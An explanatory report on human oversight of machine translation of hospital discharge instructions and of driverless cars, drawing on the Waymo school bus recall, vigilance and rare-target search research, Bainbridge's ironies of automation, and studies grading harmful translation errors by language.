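# Human Oversight of Automated Translation and Driving Where Errors Can Cause Serious Harm

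## What translators and drivers check, and what automation removes

Machine translation software translates text or speech, and driving automation software steers and brakes a vehicle for long stretches. Both are now used where a mistake can injure someone or deprive them of a right. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK. A third had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal, emergency and police services.

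Human oversight means people finding and correcting the software's errors. When people did the translating and driving, they did much of the checking as they worked. Translators noticed when a sentence they were translating made no sense, and drivers saw a child in the road while steering. An organisation that automates translation or driving has to work out separately who will do the checking.

### A discharge instruction

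Parents who do not read English need a translation of the discharge instructions, the sheet of advice that a family takes home from hospital. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) tested translations of real sheets from Seattle Children's Hospital. One instruction tells parents to check the position of their child's feeding tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, before every feed. One translation told them to check the "test tube" instead. Another left out the line about taking rescue medication when the child feels unwell. The paper gives both as examples of the most harmful grade of error.

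Before translating, professional translators ask the client for a brief that covers what the text is for, who will read it and how much education those readers have, according to Carpuat and colleagues. They also correct errors in the original, working out what the writer meant when bad punctuation or a wrong homophone makes a sentence unclear. Many specialise in a field such as medicine, and a medical translator who sees an impossible dose can query it with the ward.

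If a nurse also talks the sheet through with the parents, an interpreter, who works with live speech, makes further checks. Under the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) from NCIHC, a US professional council, interpreters ask a speaker to slow down, tell everyone present when they have not understood, and correct their own omissions as soon as possible. In a draft revision, *Prompts and Examples* has interpreters ask doctors to spell the names of unfamiliar drugs. NCIHC also wants interpreters to look for non-verbal signs of confusion. Under NCIHC's *9. Advocacy*, they may speak in their own voice to protect someone from immediate, serious harm.

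Translation software finds terms and renders the text in seconds, but it does not raise queries about the source text as a translator would. It translates whatever it receives, so an impossible dose in English becomes an impossible dose in Vietnamese. A hospital could set up a general language model to flag odd doses, but someone has to think of that and test it. The remaining checks fall to the nurse issuing the sheet, who knows what it should mean but cannot read the translation, and to the parents, who can read it but never saw the English. A bilingual reviewer could check the translation against the intended meaning, if the hospital pays for one.

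But the human checks were often missing already. Most emergency department patients who prefer a language other than English still get their instructions in English, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, and clinicians who try to translate them often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate, which the hospital cannot audit. Certified translators write such documents from scratch or with computer aids such as terminology managers, but according to *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, their translations rarely arrive in time. Martos and colleagues put the turnaround at 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly at several days. Professionals also make mistakes, and the graders in Seattle found errors that could affect care in 7% to 20% of the professionally translated passages,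 depending on the language. A hospital considering the software should therefore compare it with what its patients get now, which may be instructions they cannot read.

### A stopped school bus

On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the children who were getting off, and away down the bus's left side. No safety operator was on board, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation.

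A careful driver in that street recognises the lights and the arm and knows they are there because children may cross, including some still hidden behind the bus. The driver judges from a child's glance or half step whether the child is about to run, perhaps waves the child across, and waits until the arm folds. Many drivers are less careful. In a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), Waymo said that human drivers in Austin, Texas, committed more than 10,000 violations a year around school buses until the school district reduced the number. In January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as a Waymo car did, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

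Software replaces the driver in recognising, braking and predicting what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of a fault in the prediction. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted intentions. Afterwards, it sometimes classed a Waymo car that was waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and moved the car on.

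The software may well brake better than a person. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's claim that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed.

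A driverless car removes the second check by someone on board who knows what a stopped school bus means. Part of that check has moved to people outside the car who don't work for Waymo. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop, and that Austin's district gathered evidence of violations from cameras on its buses.

### Why fluent output can be wrong

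Engineers have built translation systems since the 1950s, first from hand-written rules and later from data. Current systems are neural networks trained on very large numbers of sentences paired with human translations. They build a translation piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation given the source sentence and the words already in place. General language models translate in much the same way, after training on text of every kind. This training makes the output fluent but doesn't ensure that it is correct. When a source word is rare, ambiguous or misspelt, the network still produces a translation, and may pick a word that fits the new sentence but not the original meaning. *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation* (Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan, 2020) cites a test in which "your child is fitting", British English for having a seizure, was translated into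 Swahili as "your child is dead". The paper also notes that neural systems may have gained some of their fluency by losing accuracy.

In the research that Carpuat and colleagues survey, clumsy wording lowers readers' trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning can mislead them more. Some users do not know they are reading a translation, because a general language model can translate as a hidden step in a longer task.

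Bad output sometimes reads awkwardly. Professional translators rated the Seattle system's Somali text 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.79 for the human translation. Its Spanish text scored 3.82, compared with 4.20 for the human translation. Martos and colleagues point to a shortage of good training documents for less widely used languages. A Somali-speaking parent might well notice that something was wrong but not be able to tell what the sheet should have said.

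### The SAE levels and their limits

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts automation into Levels 0 to 5 by which driving tasks the human and the system each perform. Three of the levels matter most for oversight.

| Level and SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
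|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System |

At SAE Level 2, the human remains the driver and must respond to things the system cannot recognise. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must react when the system issues a request to intervene. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without monitoring it. The person must also react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. At Level 4, the level of Waymo's cars, everyone on board is a passenger.

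The roles in SAE's driving automation levels follow from the system's design, so a driver who neglects the road still counts as the driver. A safety manager can use the level to learn who is supposed to be checking, but has to find out by other means whether they do.

Each system also has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as the area, roads, weather, time of day and speed. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must enforce their own limits. When a Level 4 vehicle is about to leave its domain, or one of its parts fails, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. It can do this by pulling on to the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or by stopping in its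 lane.

Both safeguards depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. According to Waymo, the sensors worked throughout the school bus cases. The car was on an ordinary street and had stopped or was stopping when the software computed the wrong next move. Nothing in that sequence would trigger a minimal risk condition.

### Four kinds of oversight

People can check automated work at different moments, and the moment decides much of what they can achieve.

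*Approval before use* means that a person accepts, corrects or rejects an output before anyone acts on it. For example, a bilingual reviewer reads a translated discharge sheet before the nurse prints it. According to Martos and colleagues, Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act requires human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential, the source is complex or technical, or the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care. Nobody can approve each movement of an automated car, so people approve the software release and the domain where it may operate. A single approval then covers an enormous number of later decisions. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026).

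*Supervision during use* means a person watches the work as it happens and can step in. A Level 2 driver does this, as does a bilingual doctor who listens while software interprets for a patient. This supervision depends on sustained attention, which tends to slip when a system is usually right, an effect researchers call automation complacency.

With *help on request*, a person joins in only when called. The Level 3 request to intervene works this way, as does Waymo's remote assistance. Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously, but answer specific questions from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. A human interpreter who asks how to spell a drug's name is also requesting help. This arrangement fails when the need for help goes unnoticed. The interpreter knows that the name is unfamiliar, but software that has misclassified a scene may not detect a problem,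 in which case it won't send a request.

*Audit afterwards* means that people examine finished work for errors, to correct the system and, where possible, the damage. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But a repair made after an audit may not work. Austin's school district kept recording violations after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established why the violations continued.

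A hospital can audit translations by having bilingual staff reread a sample of the sheets it has issued, but it may have no sheets to sample if clinicians translate by pasting text into a public website.

### Who sees the error, how long there is, and whether anyone can undo it

A person needs both texts and both languages to be sure of catching a translation error. On the ward, the nurse can read only the English and the parents can read only the translation. Some errors are obvious from the translation alone. Another of the Seattle examples warns a surgical patient to expect "changes in poetry" where the English has changes in sensation, and any reader would notice that. Nobody would notice the missing line about rescue medication, because the sheet makes sense without it. When a car passes a school bus, the bus driver and the children can see it and a camera often records it, which is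 how Austin's district could count its cases. However, these witnesses cannot stop the car.

Written translation leaves the most time for correction. Hours or days can pass between the software finishing and the patient acting on the text, though a family eager to go home will not wait days for a review. Live interpreting leaves a turn or two of conversation, and driving leaves even less time. Under SAE's definition, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals the driver to take over, while a Level 2 driver must be ready to take over immediately. At 17 mph, the speed Waymo gives for the Santa Monica car before it braked, a vehicle covers about 25 feet every second.

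A hospital can phone the parents and replace a wrong sheet, but only before they follow it. Legal errors sometimes allow a partial remedy. Vieira and colleagues mention a case in which a court dismissed evidence because police had used Google Translate to obtain consent to a search, though the search had already taken place. Most driving errors cause no harm that needs undoing. Waymo linked a dozen citations to its school bus fault but reported no collisions from it. An injury can't be undone, but engineers can study near misses before one happens. A mistranslated dose may give no such warning, since the first sign can be a sick child, and even then the family and the doctor may not suspect the translation.

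The best check depends on how much time there is and whether anyone present can recognize an error. With a written translation, there is usually some time but nobody on hand who can judge the text, so the money is probably best spent on a person who reads both languages and approves it before the patient sees it. With a driverless car, people can see an error but have almost no time to act, so most of the checking has to happen before the trip, through software testing and the choice of operating domain, and after it, through audit. Machine interpreting is harder to check than either because often nobody in the room can recognize the error, and the conversation moves on within seconds.

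## How many errors a human check catches

A hospital that pays a bilingual reviewer to read every translated sheet needs to know how many harmful errors will still reach patients. That depends on how often the software makes them, how many the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer introduces an error into a correct sentence.

### The residual error rate

Let e be the share of outputs in which the software makes a harmful error, d the detection rate, and i the rate at which the checker turns a correct output into a harmful one. Then:

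residual error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)i

The term e(1 − d) covers the software's errors the checker misses, and (1 − e)i covers the errors the checker adds. The formula assumes checkers correct every error they catch.

Suppose the software translates 10,000 sentences and 2% of them, 200, contain a harmful error. If we set i at zero for now, a reviewer who catches 80% finds 160 and leaves 40. The hospital then buys software that makes a tenth as many harmful errors, or 20 in 10,000 sentences. The reviewer, who now meets one in every 500 sentences instead of one in every 50, catches only 40% of them, so finds 8 and leaves 12. Patients are safer, but the reviewer reads 1,250 sentences for each error caught, about twenty times as many as the 63 or so before.

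These detection rates are invented. With the same rates, a smaller improvement in the software would leave patients worse off:

| Software | Harmful errors in 10,000 sentences | Detection rate | Caught | Left | Sentences read per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 | 63 |
| Half as many errors | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 250 |
| A tenth as many errors | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 | 1,250 |

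When a reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, the share of errors the reviewer misses triples, from 20% to 60%. Patients are then better off with new software only if it makes less than a third as many errors as the old.

If the reviewer also spoils one correct sentence in every thousand, perhaps by mistyping a dose, the review adds about 10 errors. This hardly matters with the original software, because the reviewer removes 160. With the best software the reviewer removes only 8, so the sheets would have fewer errors if the hospital printed them unreviewed. A check reduces harm only while ed is greater than (1 − e)i, where i is the share of correct sentences that the reviewer spoils. In driving, i is the rate of needless interventions that cause danger, such as a driver grabbing the wheel of a car that was steering correctly.

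### Attention fades within half an hour

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting U-boats over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens, despite extensive training. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved round a blank dial, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for two hours without a rest.

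Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Warning participants to expect more skips at a particular time made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories, where participants detected 67% to 85% of signals at the start and roughly 50% to 75% by the end.

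Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop paying attention for a while. Early work suggested that a fast stream of events reduces the ability to tell signals from the background, but the review notes recent challenges to that idea.

A driver supervising a Level 2 car on a quiet motorway has much the same task as Mackworth's participants, often for longer than half an hour. Reviewing a written translation is easier because the sentence stays on the page until the reviewer moves on. Breaks should help both drivers and reviewers, but reminders to concentrate probably won't do much.

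### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who work at their own pace still miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed volunteers cluttered images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects and asked whether each contained a tool. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. They also gave up sooner on images without a tool when tools were rare.

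Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single sitting and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The sitting lasted about three hours, so fatigue can't explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

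The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the second reading knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful. A better comparison was hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and few could spare the time to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

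When misses rise, false alarms tend to fall. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later account of this work, explains the pattern as a criterion shift, in which people demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely find. Translation reviewers who made the same shift would miss more harmful errors but spoil fewer correct sentences, so both d and i would fall.

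Other researchers put more weight on attention or habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes fall into a rhythm of answering "no" too quickly. A reviewer who has approved several hundred sentences in a row could easily do the same.

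None of these experiments used translations, so their results don't give a translation reviewer's detection rate. They do suggest that a reviewer with a good overall average could still miss many errors of the rarer kinds. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Harmful translation errors also come in many forms, so a reviewer who often sees wrong medical terms may still overlook a missing "not" that turns up only once every few thousand sentences.

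Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only change that improved detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common, with immediate feedback on each answer. These bursts helped searchers find rare targets afterwards, but they also led to more false alarms. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners miss rare targets too, and some evidence suggests that the bursts help them.

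*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) mixed practice trials, with known targets and feedback, into a search for a rare letter. People missed fewer targets, but when they had to find two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often they had practised finding it. Translation reviewers who practise spotting wrong doses may therefore get no better at noticing missing warnings.

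### Other work competes for attention

Volunteers in search experiments usually have only one job, while many people who oversee software have several. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automated systems and found that automation complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and practice did not remove it.

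In an experiment that Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose software was equally reliable throughout noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose software alternated between more and less reliable periods. When volunteers had only the gauges to monitor, they noticed most of the failures.

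A nurse who glances over a translated sheet between patients and a Level 2 driver who is reading messages are in a similar position to the volunteers with three tasks. It is often reasonable for people to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right, because their other work needs doing, but they then catch a smaller share of its errors. Reducing that other work may help them more than a break would.

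Parasuraman and Manzey also cover automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from software or fail to act because it gave no warning. A reviewer could accept a badly translated sentence because it has a high quality-estimation score.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with a job that only someone still doing the original work could do well. The paper is about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks.

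The argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching may overcorrect, and then struggle to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the correction was clumsy. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who takes over suddenly must act without that knowledge. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than normal running does.

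Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that alarms must do it instead, which leaves open who will notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since they can copy down readings without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

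That last objection applies less to written translation, because a bilingual reviewer can compare the output with the original and see that "test tube" is wrong, however quickly the software produced it. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills. Many of today's reviewers learned their languages' pitfalls by translating, and a hospital may find it hard to replace them if their successors have only ever corrected software output.

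Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, and wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By that standard, a Level 2 car that needs its driver to react at once is a doubtful design unless the driver has stayed attentive enough to do so. Carmakers now monitor drivers for this reason.

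The most successful systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice. Three decades later, *the ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology. The technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

### When a second check helps

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of harmful errors should together miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, but only if their misses are independent. Independence means that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error the first missed than any other error. In the example, 8 of the original software's 200 errors would then remain.

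Some errors are usually harder for everyone to catch. Suppose that 160 of the 200 errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 40 are subtle and each reviewer catches 20%. Each reviewer still catches 80% overall, but about 26 errors get past both of them, instead of the 8 that would if all errors were equally hard to catch. Nearly all of the 26 are subtle. For two equally skilled reviewers working separately, the share of errors that both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of that rate from one error to another. In this example it is 4% plus 9%, or 13%.

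*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a similar pattern in people who saw the same display twice. With some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. With others, repeated misses were no more common than chance. The experiment compared each person's two searches, and two reviewers with different training might miss fewer of the same errors.

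The same conditions can also make both reviewers worse at catching errors. When errors are rare, both reviewers catch a smaller share of them, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a sheet may skim it.

A hospital therefore gains more from checks that fail for different reasons. A simple program can compare every number in the English with every number in the translation, but it would miss a mistranslation such as "test tube". A bilingual reader may notice that mistake but overlook a wrong digit. Two people who read only the translation are a poor combination, since neither can know that a line is missing. Asking a language model to check its own translation carries a similar risk, because it may misread the source in the same way again.

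### Whether requiring oversight protects anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US researcher on technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green criticised them for assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and argued that research suggests people are poor monitors.

Green's larger complaint is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to the employee who reviews its output, which makes the tool easier to adopt. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the employee. A police force, for example, might have officers sign off machine translations of interviews in languages they can't read. The officers would catch almost none of the errors that leave the English sounding plausible,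 but the force could still tell a court that a person reviews every interview.

Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

Supporters of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and still argue that a weak check is often worth having. The radiologists in the clinic, for example, still found 70% of the cancers. Managers can also improve reviewers' conditions with breaks, fewer competing tasks and practice with feedback. This argument is stronger for written translation than for many of the government algorithms Green had in mind, because a bilingual reviewer can compare the output with the original text, while an official reviewing a prediction that someone will reoffend has no correct answer to check it against.

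The reply depends on managers knowing the detection rate, which they cannot learn from a reviewer's corrections alone. A reviewer who corrected eight errors may have found all of them or a tenth of them. Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could routinely insert known cases to assess their readers. A hospital could plant known errors in translations and remove them before a sheet reaches a patient. It would need to plant many, because if a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate still runs from about 56% to 81%.

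Planted errors are no substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not raise detection above what double screening achieved. Planted errors may also change how people work. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer that someone has deliberately made less reliable. She also cited a study in which people still made every decision themselves and performed worse because they also had to check the computer.

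Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the remaining disagreement is largely about what organisations will do in practice. Testing costs money and may produce an embarrassing figure, while an agency can often satisfy a rule that requires only review by collecting reviewers' signatures. Section 1557, the US rule on medical translation, sets no detection rate for its reviewers. If a hospital finds that its reviewers catch only 40% of planted errors, the test protects patients only if the hospital then changes the check or stops using the software for dosing instructions.

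## Measuring harmful errors in medical translation

To work out how many harmful errors get past its reviewers, a hospital first needs to know how many the software makes. People have to read a sample of the hospital's own translations, sentence by sentence, and grade the errors. A vendor's general quality score or a study of another language does not give the rate of harmful errors in those translations.

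### Sampling and grading

The sample should come from documents the hospital has issued. Text written for a test usually has fewer typing errors than what a doctor types at the end of a shift, and those errors can affect the translation. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, put 100 real emergency department instructions through Google Translate. Where the English sentence had a spelling or grammar mistake, the Chinese version contained a potentially harmful error in 11 of 44 cases (25%), compared with 8% of all sentences.

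The sample should also be random. Khoong and colleagues included extra instructions with medication changes, which probably made their rates higher than in an ordinary week. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, chose 28 sentences partly for their complexity and ambiguous words. Nine of the Chinese translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk, but we can't use that figure to estimate how often Google Translate makes such errors.

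Bilingual clinicians then read each sentence beside its translation. They judge whether the meaning is right and, if not, how badly acting on it could harm a patient. They should not know whether a person or a machine translated it. At least two should grade separately, with a third to settle differences, because raters often disagree. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations in six languages. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for Armenian but only 0.50 to 0.61 for the other five.

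Few hospitals have bilingual clinicians for every language. Khoong and colleagues therefore had translators put Google's output back into English for clinicians to grade. A second translator then rechecked the sentences that looked wrong, in case the back-translation had introduced the error. In Seattle, Martos and colleagues had professional translators grade the output and send paediatricians any error whose clinical effect they were unsure of. With this method, paediatricians would not see a harmful error that a translator confidently graded as harmless.

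Error rates should be reported separately for each language. The Seattle graders found errors that could affect care in 48% of machine-translated passages across four languages, but the rate was 7% in Spanish and 92% in Somali. The combined figure is therefore no use to a nurse caring for a Spanish- or Somali-speaking family.

### The clinical risk scale

Mehandru and colleagues used a five-step scale from a 2015 study of interpreters' errors. Three bilingual physicians graded each translation independently, considering whether a patient who reads only Chinese would understand it, and then met to agree on a final grade. They graded 11 of the 28 sentences clinically insignificant, 8 mildly clinically significant, 6 moderately clinically significant, 2 highly clinically significant, and 1 life-threatening.

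Khoong and colleagues used a three-level version of the same scale, and their examples show that the size of a mistake has little to do with its grade. One Chinese translation rendered "ED", for emergency department, as "education department room", which the clinicians graded as clinically nonsignificant. They graded another error as clinically significant because a translated list of medicines omitted the name Valium and kept only a dose of 5 mg for muscle spasm. In the life-threatening example, one ordinary word was mistranslated. The English told the patient to "hold" a kidney medicine, meaning to stop taking it, until they had spoken to their kidney doctor, but the Chinese told them to keep taking it.

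These grades are judgements about what could happen, because the researchers made the translations for the study and there were no patient outcomes to track. Two careful clinicians may disagree about whether a muddled follow-up date is a mild or a moderate risk.

A hospital also has to decide in advance which severity levels count as harmful. Mehandru's sample contains 9 harmful errors if the count starts at moderate and 17 if it starts at mild. Martos and colleagues counted every error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient, and they graded passages of 30 to 80 words, while Khoong and colleagues graded single sentences. The broader definition and longer passages both raise the Seattle rates, so the difference between 7% for Spanish in Seattle and Khoong's 2% doesn't show that software got worse.

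### How an average hides the worst errors

Many studies report a mean score out of 5, but a hospital that chooses a system by its mean score could pick the more dangerous one. Suppose one system translates 999 sentences perfectly and in the thousandth tells a patient to keep taking a drug that they should stop. If that sentence scores 1 and the rest score 5, the mean is 4.996. Another system translates the same 1,000 sentences, and its only errors are 100 slightly awkward sentences that score 4. Its mean is 4.9.

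A translation system can score well on average and still make harmful errors. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, reported a mean severity score of 4.3 out of 5, although the meaning was lost in 70 of 400 judgements. One Armenian translation replaced ibuprofen, which patients could take for pain, with an "anti-tank missile". *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026) cites an evaluation of 400 translations produced by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Raters generally found the translations readable, but some contained potentially harmful errors.

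Automated scores have the same weakness. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) assessed eight languages with software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. This approach is attractive for languages with few qualified raters, but a translation that scores well can still be unsafe, for example if its only error is "keep taking" instead of "stop taking". Mehandru and colleagues tested a quality-estimation system on their nine risky translations. It labelled two as consistent with the original and five more as keeping most of the meaning.

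A hospital's own results should therefore give the number of sentences at each step of the scale, with the full text of the worst ones.

### Google Translate from 2019 to 2024

Khoong's figures are still widely quoted but are now out of date. The 100 instruction sheets contained 647 sentences. Google Translate rendered 92% accurately in Spanish and 81% in Chinese, and 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%) could have caused significant harm. The rate of potentially harmful sentences was higher in medication instructions, at 6% in Spanish and 16% in Chinese. Patients receive whole sheets, so the rate per sheet matters more to them. If the harmful sentences were randomly distributed, about 14 of the 100 Spanish sheets and 40 of the Chinese ones would have contained at least one.

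Taira and colleagues tested translations of 20 common discharge phrases into seven languages. Volunteers who spoke the language, none of whom worked in health care, explained in English what each translation meant, and the researchers checked whether it had kept the original meaning. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian translations, and the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 38% to 71%. The volunteers were fluent in English and most had lived in the US for years, so a newly arrived patient might have understood less.

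Brewster's first study, published in 2024, compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on standardised paediatric instructions. The software did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, according to Medical Xpress (2024), 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations and 23.3% of Google's had potentially clinically significant errors, compared with 8.3% of the professionals'.

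### Language models

The newer studies mostly test general language models, and in Spanish the results are good. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed translations of 100 real instructions. One reviewer marked down one translation for its term for concussion, which the team later accepted as a regional variant. The team did not compare the model with human translators. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, describes a 2025 study that did. In that study, GPT-4o's Spanish translations of paediatric instructions matched professional quality.

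Accuracy varies by language. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in health interpreting, reports that in Russian ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and that up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

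In 2025, Brewster and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o translate 20 real instructions from a children's hospital. They reported mean ratings rather than a rate of harmful errors, so their results can rank the languages but can't show how dangerous the output was. In Armenian, ChatGPT-4o scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, while professional translators scored 3.6. The model also did poorly in Somali. In Bengali it scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5, although researchers have usually counted Bengali among the languages with too little digital text. A hospital could not have predicted the Bengali result from that classification and would have had to test the model.

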